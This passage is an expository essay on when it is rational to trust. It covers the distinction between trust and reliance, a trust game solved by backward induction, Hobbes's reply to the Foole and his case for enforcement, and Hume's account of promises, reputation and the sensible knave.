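# When it is rational to trust: Hobbes, Hume, Kant, Sidgwick and their successors

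## What trust is, and why going first is a problem

Trust is a willingness to depend on other people in matters where they could do harm by failing, and may even gain by it. Philosophers have treated it as an attitude, a belief or a kind of bet, while economists have mostly treated it as a problem of choice. Faulkner (2017) gives everyday examples in *The Problem of Trust*. Two traders shake hands on a deal and sign nothing. A mechanic tells a car owner that the car needs a lot of work, and the owner does not ask another garage for a quote. Someone leaves a closed diary on a desk where their partner will see it. In each case, the person could have taken a precaution, such as a contract, another quote or a locked drawer, but went without it. The other trader can then default, the mechanic can pad the bill, and the partner can read the diary. Philosophers have long asked when it is reasonable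 to go without the precaution, and their answers depend partly on what trust is.

### Trust and reliance

Reliance is broader than trust. To rely on someone or something is to act on the supposition that they will perform, whatever the reason for supposing so. Richard Holton, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, held that a person who relies on an event need only plan around its happening, even if they doubt that it will. People rely on buses, chairs and alarm clocks. Someone whose alarm fails may be late and annoyed, but it would be odd for them to feel betrayed.

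In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by the possibility of betrayal. Her example is Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. In another of her cases, shoppers go on buying food at the local shop after someone has poisoned goods on its shelves, because they have to eat and they count on the newly hired guards to frighten poisoners off. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she wrote. Faulkner also holds that need can force a person to rely, whereas trusting involves willingly taking an optimistic view of the other person's motives.

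A truster accepts some vulnerability and counts on the trustee to be both competent and willing to do a particular thing. A trustee who is both is trustworthy in that respect. A mechanic may be honest but clumsy, or skilled but crooked. Most of the philosophical argument concerns willingness, because betrayal is a failure of willingness. Checking reduces the truster's risk, but a car owner who stands over the mechanic all afternoon has at some point stopped trusting and started supervising.

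Kelsall argues in a 2024 article that trust does not require reliance, only the belief that the other person would keep a commitment if we relied on them. This account fits our trust in an old friend we have asked nothing of for years. The disagreement makes little difference to the question of when trust is rational, because that question becomes pressing when someone acts on their trust and has something to lose.

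### What trust adds to reliance

On the simplest account, trust is only a favourable estimate of the risk. *Trust as an intrinsic good, moral reason to trust* (Cohen 2023) quotes the standard statement of this view, by the sociologist Diego Gambetta: to trust people is to think it probable enough that they will do something useful to us, or at least harmless, that we would consider cooperating with them. The political theorist Russell Hardin also treated trust as an expectation, but one based on "encapsulated interest", in which the truster thinks that the trustee wants the relationship to continue and therefore counts the truster's interests among their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that is difficult for Hardin's view. An employer treats the women on his staff well because he wants them around to daydream about. He is reliable and has a strong interest in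 keeping them, yet the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew why.

Baier held that trust differs from mere reliance because it is reliance on the other person's goodwill. This explains why people feel betrayed when trust is broken, but it seems too strong, because people often trust strangers without any view of their goodwill. It also seems too weak, because, as Holton observed, a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Holton proposed that trusting means treating someone as a responsible person and being ready to feel betrayed by them. His critics replied that this leaves open when feeling betrayed would be justified, since a trustee can fail by pure accident. Katherine Hawley answered that to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet it. In her example, which the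 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reproduces, a colleague always brings too much lunch. A friend who relies on the leftovers has no complaint on the day there are none, but may well have one if the two had planned to eat together. Andrew Kirton offers a counterexample to Hawley's account, in which an enlisted sailor in the water after a sinking trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, and felt betrayed when they did their duty.

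None of these definitions has won general acceptance. The choice between them affects how we describe a remedy such as a court that punishes defaulters. On Gambetta's definition, the court makes it rational to trust people who might otherwise default, whereas on Baier's it gives us a reason to rely on their fear of punishment, which has little to do with trust. The practical difficulty arises whichever definition we choose because, as Faulkner points out, trusting someone includes relying on them, so if relying on them is irrational, trusting them is too.

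### The standard exchange

An example with fixed payoffs shows the difficulty precisely. A and B each hold 10 units of money. A can keep her 10 or give it to B. If she gives it to him, the amount doubles, so B holds 30, and he then either returns 15 or keeps everything. They cannot sign a binding agreement beforehand, and B knows what A has done when he chooses. This is the standard exchange, and it can end in three ways.

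| What happens | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps her 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A hands it over and B returns 15 | 15 | 15 |
| A hands it over and B keeps everything | 0 | 30 |

B's competence is not in doubt here, since anyone can hand back 15. Everything turns on his willingness.

The usual way to predict what A and B will do is backward induction, which means reasoning from the last choice back to the first. B chooses last, when he already has the money and can no longer affect A's decision to send it. He can have 15 or 30, and if he cares only about his own money, he keeps the 30. A can foresee this, so she expects 10 if she keeps her money and 0 if she sends it. She keeps it, and both finish with 10, although both could have finished with 15. The same reasoning applies to a version for student experiments from EconPort, an online economics handbook, in which the stake is five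 dollars and triples when sent.

The sociologist Raub spells out the assumptions behind this result. Each player cares only about their own money, is rational in the game theorist's sense, knows the payoffs, and knows that the other player knows them. The exact amounts hardly matter, as long as A prefers honoured trust to no exchange and no exchange to betrayal, while B prefers betrayal to honoured trust and honoured trust to no exchange. Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014) have the same kind of structure in mind when they define a social dilemma as a situation in which rational players reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another available outcome.

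A need not be greedy to hold back. She would happily settle for 15 each, and stays out only because she can work out that B would keep the 30. Betrayal wastes nothing, since the two have 30 between them whether or not B shares it, but if A stays out they have only 20. B's freedom to cheat therefore leaves him 5 worse off. Before A decides, he would be better off as the sort of person who could not keep the 30, or at least as someone A could recognise as that sort of person. Promising does not obviously help him, since a promise is only words and the choice between 15 and 30 will look the same when he comes to make it. Several theories of rational trustworthiness are attempts to find something in B that would make that choice look different.

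### What makes the problem hard

Real traders hand over money first every day, often for good reasons. Faulkner uses three conditions to isolate the cases where the usual reasons are missing. First, the truster needs to rely on the trustee but could end up worse off for doing so. Second, the dealing is a one-off or one of a fixed number. Third, the truster knows nothing about the trustee's own motives, but knows that people in general have a motive to be unreliable. Without that general knowledge, A could not run the backward induction, because she would have no idea that B prefers 30 to 15.

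Repeated dealings are excluded because they can give B a selfish reason to share. Suppose that A and B meet repeatedly, each starting every round with 10, and that A will never hand over her money again if B once keeps it all. Keeping everything today earns B 15 more than sharing would, but he then ends each later round with 10 instead of 15. If he expects more than three further rounds, sharing pays better. This is an example of what Hardin calls encapsulated interest, because B has reason to look after A's interests if he wants the dealings to continue.

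Now suppose both know there will be exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, there are no later rounds to protect, so B will keep everything and A will not send. Nothing B does in the ninth round can then affect the tenth, so he has no reason to share in the ninth either, and A will not send then. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so A never sends, and each ends with 100 when each could have had 150. A known, fixed number of rounds is therefore as bad as a single one. A strictly one-off exchange must also be private, because if others could learn how B behaved, concern for his reputation would give him the same reason to share that later rounds would.

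One can escape the problem by adding future dealings or a fine for cheats, or by finding out more about B. Faulkner calls these external solutions, because they make reliance reasonable by removing one of the conditions that caused the problem. He takes the contrast between external and internal solutions from David Gauthier, a philosopher who tried to derive morality from rational choice and who complained that external solutions miss the point. Gauthier wanted an internal solution, on which it is rational to cooperate because both sides benefit, even with all three conditions in force. Whether any internal solution exists is one of the main points in dispute. Yet people do hand money to strangers, and largely do so in the laboratory too. Faulkner compares the problem to other sceptical problems in philosophy, where an argument seems to rule out something that everybody does.

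### Two questions and three kinds of reason

The question for A is whether it is rational to trust, and the question for B is whether it is rational to keep faith, that is, to do what he was trusted or promised to do even though he would gain by betraying that trust. If B has good reason to keep faith and A knows that he acts on good reasons, A has grounds for going first. If keeping faith is always foolish when cheating is safe, then the more rational A takes B to be, the less she should give him. But the answer to one question does not always settle the other. A may reasonably trust a man who returns the money out of habit, whether or not he has any reason to. And B may have excellent reasons to keep faith that A, who has never met him, cannot know about.

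Cohen distinguishes several senses in which writers on trust use the phrase "reasons to trust". An evidential reason is a reason to believe that the trustee will perform, such as B's having returned the money to others or having a business to protect. An instrumental reason is a reason to act because the act serves one's own ends, and A has one because 15 is more than 10. Neither is enough for A by itself, because she needs to weigh how likely B is to perform against what she stands to gain and lose. The payoffs determine how likely his performance must be for trusting to be worthwhile. A moral reason is a reason to act whether or not the act serves one's own ends. B clearly may have one, since A has made herself depend on him. Cohen argues that A may have one as well, because relying on someone's commitment treats that person as a moral agent, though he allows that this reason gives way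 when trusting would be too dangerous. Evidential reasons about his own conduct are of little use to B, since he has to decide what to do with the 30 rather than predict it.

Baier remarked on how little the great moral philosophers had written about trust as such. They did write a good deal about promises and contracts, which raise both A's question and B's. Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), in *Leviathan* (1651), held that going first is reasonable where some power can compel the other party to follow, and unreasonable otherwise. David Hume (1711–1776), in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) and *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), traced the keeping of promises to conventions that people find useful and come to approve of. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), argued that reason itself forbids a lying promise, whatever the liar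 would gain. Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900), in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), concluded that reason supports both self-interest and the general good, and found no way to rank them where they conflict.

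## Hobbes: trust is reasonable where someone can enforce it

In *Leviathan*, published as the English Civil War was ending, Hobbes described distrust as what a sensible person feels when no government exists, not as a fault of character. He thought the cure was a power strong enough to make distrust unnecessary.

### Distrust without a government

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes the state of nature, meaning life with no common power over people. The weakest person can still kill the strongest, by a plot or with help, so strength makes nobody safe. When two people want something they cannot share, both have some hope of getting it, and they become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house has to expect others to come and take it, and the takers then face the same danger. Hobbes calls this distrust "diffidence" and lists it with competition and glory as the main causes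 of quarrel. He thinks the reasonable response is "anticipation", which means overpowering other people before they become dangerous.

This can happen even if not everyone is aggressive. Some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. Others would gladly live within modest bounds, but they have to expand too, because they would not last long if they only defended what they had while the conquerors grew. Similarly, A holds back in the standard exchange without being greedy.

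Hobbes knew that readers would find this picture insulting, and he asked them to look at their own habits. A man arms himself for a journey, locks his doors at night and locks his chests at home, even though he knows there are laws and officers to protect him. Hobbes asks what such a man thinks of his fellow citizens, his children and his servants.

### The person who performs first

In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes defines a contract as a mutual transfer of rights. If the goods and the money change hands together, neither party needs to trust the other. A covenant is a contract in which at least one party performs later and the other trusts them in the meantime. In a covenant of mutual trust, both perform later. Hobbes holds that in the state of nature any reasonable suspicion voids such a covenant, because whoever performs first has no assurance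 that the other will follow, and "does but betray himself to his enemy". Suppose A and B, with no government over them, agree that A will send B 10 and B will return 15. Once A has reason to suspect B, she no longer owes him the 10 and would be foolish to send it.

Hobbes adds that the reason for suspicion must be new. If A knew that B was a cheat when she made the agreement, she cannot use this as an excuse later, since it did not stop her from promising. People in the state of nature judge for themselves whether their fears are justified, however, which weakens this restriction. A party who has already received the benefit must keep the agreement. A prisoner of war released on a promise of ransom already has his life, so he owes the money, even though he promised out of fear and no court will make him pay.

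So Hobbes gives A and B different answers. He says that the laws of nature, the rules that reason discovers for staying alive, always bind in conscience (*in foro interno*), so A must sincerely want a world in which people keep their covenants. The laws bind in outward action (*in foro externo*) only when others can be expected to keep them too. Someone who keeps every promise where nobody else does makes himself a prey to others.

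B's word cannot give A the assurance she needs, because "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word". Hobbes finds only two things in human nature that could strengthen it. One is pride in not needing to break one's word, which he calls "a generosity too rarely found to be presumed on", especially among people who pursue wealth, power or pleasure, as he thinks most people do. The other is fear, either of God or of other people. Without a government, two people can only make each other swear by the god each of them fears. Fear of other people is usually stronger, but it depends on someone whose power is plain to see. Hobbes writes in chapter 17 that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". Once a power can compel both parties, A's fear that B will not keep the agreement stops being reasonable, and she must go first if she has agreed to. In Faulkner's terms, this is an external solution.

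### How large the penalty must be

In chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes says that the punishment must be greater than the benefit people expect from breaking the covenant. In the standard exchange, B gains 15 by betraying A. If a court catches every betrayal, a penalty of slightly more than 15 will deter him. If it catches only some, and B weighs the penalty by his chance of suffering it, the penalty times that chance must exceed 15.

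| Betrayals the court catches | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| All | 15 |
| Half | 30 |
| One in five | 75 |
| One in a hundred | 1,500 |

A court that only makes cheats pay what they owe will therefore not deter B. If it catches half of them, B can expect 22.5 from cheating (30 half the time and 15 otherwise), compared with 15 from honesty. Since B holds only 30 at the end of the exchange, a court that catches half or fewer must threaten something besides that money, such as his other property or his liberty.

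Enforcement also has a cost. The exchange makes A and B better off by a total of 10, so if policing it costs more than that, they would do better not to deal. Effective threats cost little because the court rarely has to carry them out, but it still has to watch for violations.

### The Foole's argument

Sometimes the gain from cheating is larger than any penalty the cheat has reason to expect. Hobbes has an imaginary opponent, the Foole, raise this case. The name comes from Psalm 14, where the fool says in his heart that there is no God. Hobbes's Foole says that there is no justice either.

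Hobbes's Foole argues that since everyone is responsible for their own survival and contentment, there can be no reason why people should not do whatever they think will serve those ends, including making covenants or not, and keeping or breaking them. He admits that covenants exist and that people may call it injustice to break one. But he asks whether, setting aside the fear of God, injustice may sometimes agree with the reason that tells people to seek their own good. This seems most likely when the prize is big enough to put the cheat beyond the reach of other people's blame and power, as a kingdom would. According to the jurist Edward Coke, an heir condemned for treason still inherits the crown, and the condemnation lapses at that moment. The Foole concludes that an heir who kills his father for the throne acts unjustly but not unreasonably.

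Corsa (2011), in *Thomas Hobbes' Response to the Fool*, reduces the Fool's argument to two premises: a person can sometimes reasonably believe that breaking a covenant will benefit him, and whenever he can reasonably believe this, breaking it is reasonable. Hobbes cannot reject the second premise, because his reply treats "against reason" as meaning against the benefit of the person who has to perform. He therefore has to deny that anyone can reasonably expect to benefit, which is a claim about what happens to people who break covenants.

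### Hobbes's reply

Hobbes defends keeping a promise only when the other party has already performed or some power exists to make them perform. He excludes promises where neither side has any security, since those were never valid covenants. His defense applies to B, who already has A's money.

Hobbes also says we should judge an act by what the agent could foresee. A man who stakes his house on a lottery ticket has acted foolishly even if he wins. The Foole therefore cannot prove his case by pointing to traitors who became kings.

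Hobbes's argument rests mainly on the need for allies. In a state of war nobody can survive by his own strength or wit, so everyone needs confederates, who expect the same defence from each other. Someone who breaks his covenant, and so declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him, can count only on himself for protection. A group would accept or keep him only by mistake, and he cannot reasonably stake his life on other people's mistakes, since he dies if they throw him out. Hobbes also argues that taking a crown by rebellion is unreasonable, because nobody can reasonably expect to succeed and a successful rebel teaches others to treat him in the same way.

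Here the penalty comes from the allies, who refuse to deal with B again. Vanderschraaf (2009), in *The Invisible Foole*, treats the reply as an argument about repeated dealings in a community where people deal with anyone who has a clean record and refuse anyone who has cheated an honest partner. The calculation is the same as in the repeated exchange between A and B, except that a refusal by anyone in the community now counts against the cheat. Vanderschraaf finds that the argument holds only if members expect enough future dealings, actually refuse cheats, and know who the cheats are. If they trust everybody regardless, B should cheat every time, and if they trust nobody, he loses nothing by robbing the rare person who does trust him. Gossip may not reveal who the cheats are. In computer simulations where members exchange blacklists, cheats who blacklist their own victims do better than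 members who deal honestly. Vanderschraaf concludes that Hobbes has not settled the matter, because he never shows that real communities meet these conditions.

### The secret cheat

Hobbes says that a man who breaks his covenant "declareth" his opinion by doing so, but a man who cheats in secret declares nothing. Kiesselbach (2010), in *Hobbes's Struggle with Contractual Obligation*, objects that Hobbes's reply to the Foole applies only to breakers whom other people can identify. The Foole can accept the reply and recommend cheating only when one can expect to get away with it. The standard exchange, played once and in private, is such a case. B can foresee that nobody will find out, so his 30 doesn't depend on luck or on anyone making a mistake about him afterwards.

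Kinch Hoekstra argues that Hobbes never meant to refute this kind of Foole. Hobbes writes that the Foole speaks in his heart "and sometimes also with his tongue", and Hoekstra takes his target to be the declared Foole, who announces his policy or breaks covenants so openly that he might as well have announced it. On this reading Hobbes's reply is sound but modest, and it leaves the silent Foole unanswered. Peter Hayes replied that the silent Foole is the only one worth arguing against. Robson (2015), in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, agrees with Hayes about the target, since hardly anyone would be imprudent enough to announce such a policy.

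Hobbes revised the passage for his Latin edition of 1668 and cut the words about declaring. Kiesselbach takes this as a sign that Hobbes had noticed the weakest point in his argument and could not fix it, whereas Hoekstra sees only a small adjustment. The deletion is consistent with both readings. Hobbes does not ask in either edition what follows if someone can cheat safely.

Hobbes's remark about other people's errors has some force against secret cheating as a policy. Others keep a secret cheat among them only because they do not know he cheats, and he cannot count on their ignorance lasting. If each betrayal carries a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of getting through twenty undetected is about 36 per cent. Robson adds that the early betrayals bring heavy guilt, and that a cheat who grows numb to it will cheat more often, which makes discovery more likely. A successful cheat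 also learns how easy cheating is, and may come to suspect everyone around him. These drawbacks vary from person to person, as Robson admits, and a man with three months to live might reasonably ignore them.

None of this rules out a single safe betrayal for a large prize. Gregory Kavka objected in general terms that if discovery is unlikely enough and the gain large enough, reason favours the breach. He still defended Hobbes's conclusion, arguing that people choose rules to live by rather than each act separately, and that where a disaster such as expulsion is possible they should not gamble on the ordinary calculation of gains and losses. The principle needs some limit, since people reasonably run small risks of death for modest gains whenever they cross a road to buy a newspaper. Gauthier instead argues that committing oneself to a choice that looks worse than the immediate alternatives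 can be best overall when other people know one's preferences and act on that knowledge. Lovett, in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, similarly reads the reply as an unfinished argument for the prudence of binding oneself. Kavka's defence depends on the danger of exposure, whereas Gauthier appeals to the advantage of being someone others will deal with, which requires that they can tell one is committed. Robson says that Jean Hampton and Gauthier both take Hobbes to mean that keeping covenants never conflicts with pursuing one's own interest. If he did mean that, one safe and profitable betrayal is enough to prove him wrong.

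### Prudence and the just man

Hobbes mostly treats morality as a branch of prudence. He says the laws of nature are "conclusions, or theorems" about how people preserve themselves, and are properly laws only if we think of them as commands of God. He defines injustice as the breaking of a covenant and says there is no injustice until some power exists to enforce covenants. On this account, B's moral reason to return the 15 is an instrumental reason, based on his long-term interests.

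Yet a little after the reply to the Foole, Hobbes describes a just man who does not seem to fit this account. He takes all the care he can to act justly, and a few lapses of passion or error do not cost him the title. An unjust man may keep his covenants out of fear, but he remains unjust because he is moved by the apparent benefit. Hobbes says that conduct is truly just when it comes from a rare nobility or courage "by which a man scorns to be beholden" to fraud or a broken promise for his contentment. A man with this quality would return A's 15 even if nobody were watching.

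Kiesselbach points out that, by this test, someone who keeps covenants for the reasons Hobbes gives the Foole would be an unjust man. He thinks Hobbes slipped into a different idea of justice because he had lost faith in the argument from prudence. *Reason and Justice*, a 2023 article on the dispute with the Foole, attributes the vagueness of the reply to an unresolved tension between what John Rawls called the rational and the reasonable, roughly the pursuit of one's own ends and the willingness to live with others on fair terms. Corsa finds no slip. On his reading, a just character is itself in a person's interest, because other people eventually recognise an unjust person and treat him terribly, and because nobody can reach the greatest happiness without being just. That gives B a good reason to become a just man. It is less clear whether it gives him a reason to return the money on the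 one occasion when his character will not show.

Either way, A cannot build her plans on meeting a just man, since Hobbes himself calls this nobility rare. She needs the court.

### Who guards the enforcer?

A court that can take more than 30 from B can take it from A as well. Hobbes gives this power to a sovereign, who may be one person or an assembly. The subjects covenant with each other to obey, and the sovereign is not a party to the covenant, so nothing the sovereign does can break it. A no longer has to depend on B, but she now depends on someone far stronger whom she cannot take to court.

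Hobbes answers in the following chapters partly by comparing the abuses of government with the miseries of civil war. Any government will have its abuses, but he thinks the worst of them hardly compare with those miseries. He also argues that a monarch's private interest coincides with the public's, since a king cannot be rich if his subjects are poor. The standard exchange illustrates this second argument. Under a working court A and B each end with 15, which is 5 more than if they had not dealt. A sovereign could charge each of them 4 per exchange and they would still want to deal. After four exchanges he would have collected 32, more than he could get by seizing the whole 30 once. A ruler therefore has reason to leave his subjects enough to go on trading, but only if he expects to stay in power long enough to benefit.

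Hobbes also thought that the demand for a guard over the sovereign defeats itself, because any power able to restrain the sovereign would be the real sovereign, and the same demand would then apply to it. Anderson, in *Hobbes, Locke, and Hume on Trust and the Education of the Passions*, describes Hobbes's sovereign as still answerable to God for the people's welfare, though this would give little reassurance to a subject who doubts the sovereign's piety.

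John Locke (1632–1704) objected that it makes no sense to guard against polecats and foxes and then think it safety to be devoured by lions. The objection is hard to escape, and Hobbes's own premises support it. Hobbes says that nobody is a fit judge in his own cause, yet the sovereign judges every dispute between himself and a subject. He also says that generosity is too rare to rely on. In the European Hobbes Society's *On J. Matthew Hoye*, a reply to critics, Hoye argues that Hobbes's theory of law depends on the sovereign's having eminent virtue. If he is right, subjects have to rely on the kind of character that Hobbes told A not to expect in B.

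Hobbes seems to have grown less sure in later works. Kiesselbach cites *Behemoth*, Hobbes's history of the civil war, in which he considers whether a man must obey a tyrant who orders him to execute his own father, and answers only that no one has ever heard of a king so inhuman. In a later dialogue on the common law, Hobbes wants the sovereign to consult parliament regularly. Locke and Hume went further and wanted to divide power among several people to "economize on trust", a phrase Anderson quotes from John Dunn. Each officeholder can then do less damage, and the others have a motive to stop him unless they would profit more by joining him.

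## Hume: convention, reputation and character

Hobbes thought that A could not reasonably go first unless some power stood ready to punish B. Hume thought that people could give each other a good deal of security without such a power, because they deal with each other repeatedly and most of them come to care about being honest. Anderson notes that Hume explicitly rejected Hobbes's claim that people without government could not trust each other. In Hume's account, sexual attraction produces families, parents train their children to follow rules, and families living side by side find that further rules help to keep the peace. But affection does not reach far beyond friends and relations, so strangers who want something from each other still face the difficulty of going first.

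### The two farmers

In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section from the third book of the *Treatise* (1740), Hume imagines two neighbours whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain if they worked together on both fields. The farmer whose corn ripens tomorrow has no kindness for his neighbour and knows the neighbour has none for him. If he helps today, he will have to rely on the neighbour's gratitude tomorrow, and he expects to be disappointed. So he leaves the neighbour to work alone, the neighbour treats him the same way, and "both of us lose our harvests for want of mutual confidence and security".

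The farmer who would have to help first is in A's position, except that he has a day's labour instead of her 10. Neither farmer is violent or a thief, and secure property would not save the harvest. Hume points out that people can hand over only particular things that are present. They cannot hand over a house twenty leagues away, ten bushels of corn not yet measured out of the heap, or tomorrow's work. In such dealings one side has to perform first and wait for the other.

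Hume calls gratitude a slender security because many people are ungrateful. When a helper acts only to get something back, his motive also weakens the other person's debt to him and sets a selfish example.

### Why promising needs a convention

The obvious remedy is for the neighbour to promise his help. Hume argues that two people who had never lived in a society could not make promises, even if they could read each other's thoughts, because no thought in either mind would amount to promising.

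Hume asks what mental act the words "I promise" express, and concludes that it could only be willing the obligation itself. He rules out a resolution, because a resolution alone never obliges anyone, and a desire, because people promise to do things they openly dislike. He also rules out willing the action, because the will affects only what someone does now, while a promise concerns the future. But he thinks willing an obligation is absurd, because on his theory obligations depend on feelings. We say that someone has a duty to do something when its omission displeases us in a certain way, and we can no more produce that displeasure by choice than change "the motions of the heavens".

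Hume's second argument starts from the premise that an action can be a duty only if human nature supplies some motive for it besides the sense of duty. Fathers ought to look after their children, for example, but most would do so out of affection anyway, and we blame a neglectful father for lacking that affection. Hume finds no such motive for keeping promises. Cohon (2006), in *Hume on Promises and the Peculiar Act of the Mind*, explains why the usual candidates fail. A trustworthy borrower repays a bank whose welfare means nothing to her, and would repay even a lender who was going to ruin himself with the money. Repaying only out of self-interest would show prudence, and repaying only out of public spirit would show loyalty to her group. A person of her word keeps a promise because she made it, and this motive presupposes that promises bind.

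Hume concludes that promising is a human invention that works by redirecting selfishness. The farmer learns to help a neighbour he does not care about, because he foresees that the neighbour will return the service in the hope of another. Once the neighbour has received the help, he can see what he would lose by refusing to return it. Friends still do each other favours without keeping accounts, so people need a way to mark the dealings in which they do expect a return, and they use the words "I promise" to do so. A man who uses them states his resolution and also "subjects himself to the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails. This explains how B's promise could affect his choice between 15 and 30 after A has sent the money. If he breaks his promise and keeps the 30, he loses her future trust, and perhaps other people's as well.

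On Hume's account, people did not have to promise to keep their promises, since that would have been circular. Each person sees that keeping promises serves their interests, lets others know it, and sees that the others feel the same. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* cites his comparison with two people who row a boat together without ever promising to.

Hume supports this account by pointing to odd features of promises. A man who secretly intends to break a promise is still bound by it, but someone who is plainly joking is not. Theologians held that a sacrament is void if the priest secretly withholds his intention, but nobody applies that rule to promises, since it would ruin commerce. A wounded man who promises a surgeon a fee owes the money, but people commonly think a promise made to a robber has no force, even though fear prompts both. Hobbes, by contrast, held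 that a prisoner released on a promise of ransom must pay. For Hume, the difference between the surgeon and the robber depends only on public interest and convenience.

### From interest to conscience

Hume thinks promises gain their force in two stages, and that interest is "the first obligation" to keep them. Even a short experience of society teaches people that they do better when they can rely on each other's word, and anyone who makes a promise has an immediate interest in keeping it. Later, "a sentiment of morals concurs with interest", and Hume attributes this sentiment to public interest, education and the "artifices of politicians".

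Hume says that the feeling against breaking promises grows in the same way as the feeling against taking other people's property. In a small group, everyone can see the damage that a cheat does. In a large society, a single breach does little visible harm, so people find it harder to see their interest in avoiding it. But they still sympathise with the victims, even distant strangers, and so disapprove of the cheat. They disapprove so regularly that it becomes a general rule, which they also apply to themselves. Parents and politicians strengthen the habit. People also come to imagine that the speaker created the obligation by willing it, which Hume argues is impossible. Cohon suggests that we accept this fiction because we expect every virtue to have a natural motive, as kindness does, and so we invent such a motive for keeping promises.

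The first stage gives B an instrumental reason to return the 15, and the second gives him a moral one. If his education has worked, he may return the money even when his only reason is that he cares about being honest.

### What a reputation is worth

Hume gives no figures for the penalty, but it can be calculated for the standard exchange. Suppose A and B repeat it as before, with one betrayal ending A's trust for good, but with no known last round, so backward induction cannot start. Each dealing is worth to B a fraction d of the one before, where d lies between 0 and 1. A d of 0.9 could reflect B's impatience, or a one-in-ten chance after each dealing that there will not be another.

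If B always keeps faith, he receives 15 now, then 15d, then 15d², and so on, which adds up to 15/(1 − d). If he betrays A now, he receives 30 and then 10 in every later round, which adds up to 30 + 10d/(1 − d). Keeping faith is at least as good when

15/(1 − d) ≥ 30 + 10d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 15 ≥ 30 − 20d, so d must be at least 3/4. When d is 3/4, all the later rounds together are worth as much to B as three rounds today, so losing 5 in each of them exactly cancels his gain of 15.

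The penalty deters B only if A refuses him for long enough. If she refuses him for three rounds and then forgives him, he loses less than 15 in present value, so he does better by betraying her however patient he is. If she refuses him for four rounds, he keeps faith only if d is about 0.89 or more.

In Hume's account, someone who cheats also loses the trust of other people. If B deals with A and three others in every round, and all four refuse him after he cheats A, he gains 15 once and loses 20 in each later round. A d of 3/7, about 0.43, is then enough to deter him. But B can avoid this by cheating all four in the same round, which brings the threshold back to 3/4. Gossip therefore protects people best when B has to deal with them one at a time.

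Hume doubted that people look far enough ahead for this to be enough. As Anderson explains, the temptations to betray trust are concrete and near, while the benefits of a trusting society are abstract and remote, which in effect makes d too low. Hume's solution is government, which gives magistrates an immediate interest in enforcing justice. He therefore keeps Hobbes's court, but mainly as a remedy for short-sightedness. He thinks a society can manage without a court as long as there is little to gain by injustice.

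### The sensible knave

Hobbes's reply to the Foole answers someone who breaks covenants openly, but does not clearly apply to someone who cheats in secret. Hume discusses the secret cheat in *Conclusion*, the ninth section of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. His "sensible knave", an intelligent and level-headed one, knows that society could not survive without honesty. But he also sees that one profitable betrayal will not destroy it, so he "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions".

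The same calculation can show where the exceptions lie. Suppose that B can sometimes pass off a betrayal as bad luck, and that A discovers the truth with probability c. If she does, she never sends money again, and otherwise she carries on as before. B still gains 15 by cheating, but he now loses the 5 in each later round only with probability c. He keeps faith when

5cd/(1 − d) ≥ 15,

which means that d must be at least 3/(3 + c).

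| Betrayals that A discovers | d must be at least | Equivalent number of later dealings |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 3 |
| Half | 0.86 | 6 |
| One in five | 0.94 | 15 |
| One in twenty | 0.98 | 60 |

The last column shows how many later dealings would outweigh the gain if B valued each as highly as today's. If A never discovers the truth, no value of d below 1 is high enough.

The knave can also choose when to cheat. If d is 0.95, A's future trust is worth 95 to B, so at the usual stakes B gains by cheating whenever the chance of discovery is below about 16 per cent. If the stakes are seven times as high, he gains 105 by cheating and should do so even if A is certain to find out.

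Pigden, in *A 'Sensible Knave'?*, argues that Jane Austen saw more clearly than Hume that, in a society divided by class and sex, a knave who behaves decently towards his equals and superiors can often exploit his inferiors without losing the trust of anyone whose trust he needs. His victims may know exactly what he did, but they cannot damage his reputation if nobody heeds their complaints. Pigden's main example is Mr Elliot in *Persuasion*, who is ungrateful, greedy and deceitful, yet successful and reasonably happy.

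### Hume's answer

Hume admits that if a man thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer, it will be "a little difficult" to find one that satisfies him. If his heart does not rebel against the knave's maxims, he has lost "a considerable motive to virtue", and we can expect him to act as he thinks.

Hume then says that other people are stopped by their dislike of treachery, which in "ingenuous natures", meaning frank and honest ones, outweighs any prospect of profit. Such people need peace of mind, a sense of their own integrity and satisfaction with their past conduct to be happy. In a private one-off exchange, B returns the 15 if he values these things at more than the extra 15 he could keep, and Hume thinks an honest man would not trade them for any sum.

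Hume adds that knaves often fail by their own standards. They mean to cheat moderately and secretly, but they give in to a tempting opportunity and ruin themselves. This point is weaker, because a more careful knave would have let the opportunity pass.

In his last argument, Hume grants the knave secrecy and success. Even then, he says, knaves are "the greatest dupes", because they have given up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws". He adds that people need little to live on and that the best pleasures cost nothing: conversation, society, study, health, the beauties of nature and, above all, "the peaceful reflection on one's own conduct".

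### Does the answer succeed?

Hume's critics disagree about whether his theory leaves honest people with any real obligation and whether he has shown that the knave makes a mistake.

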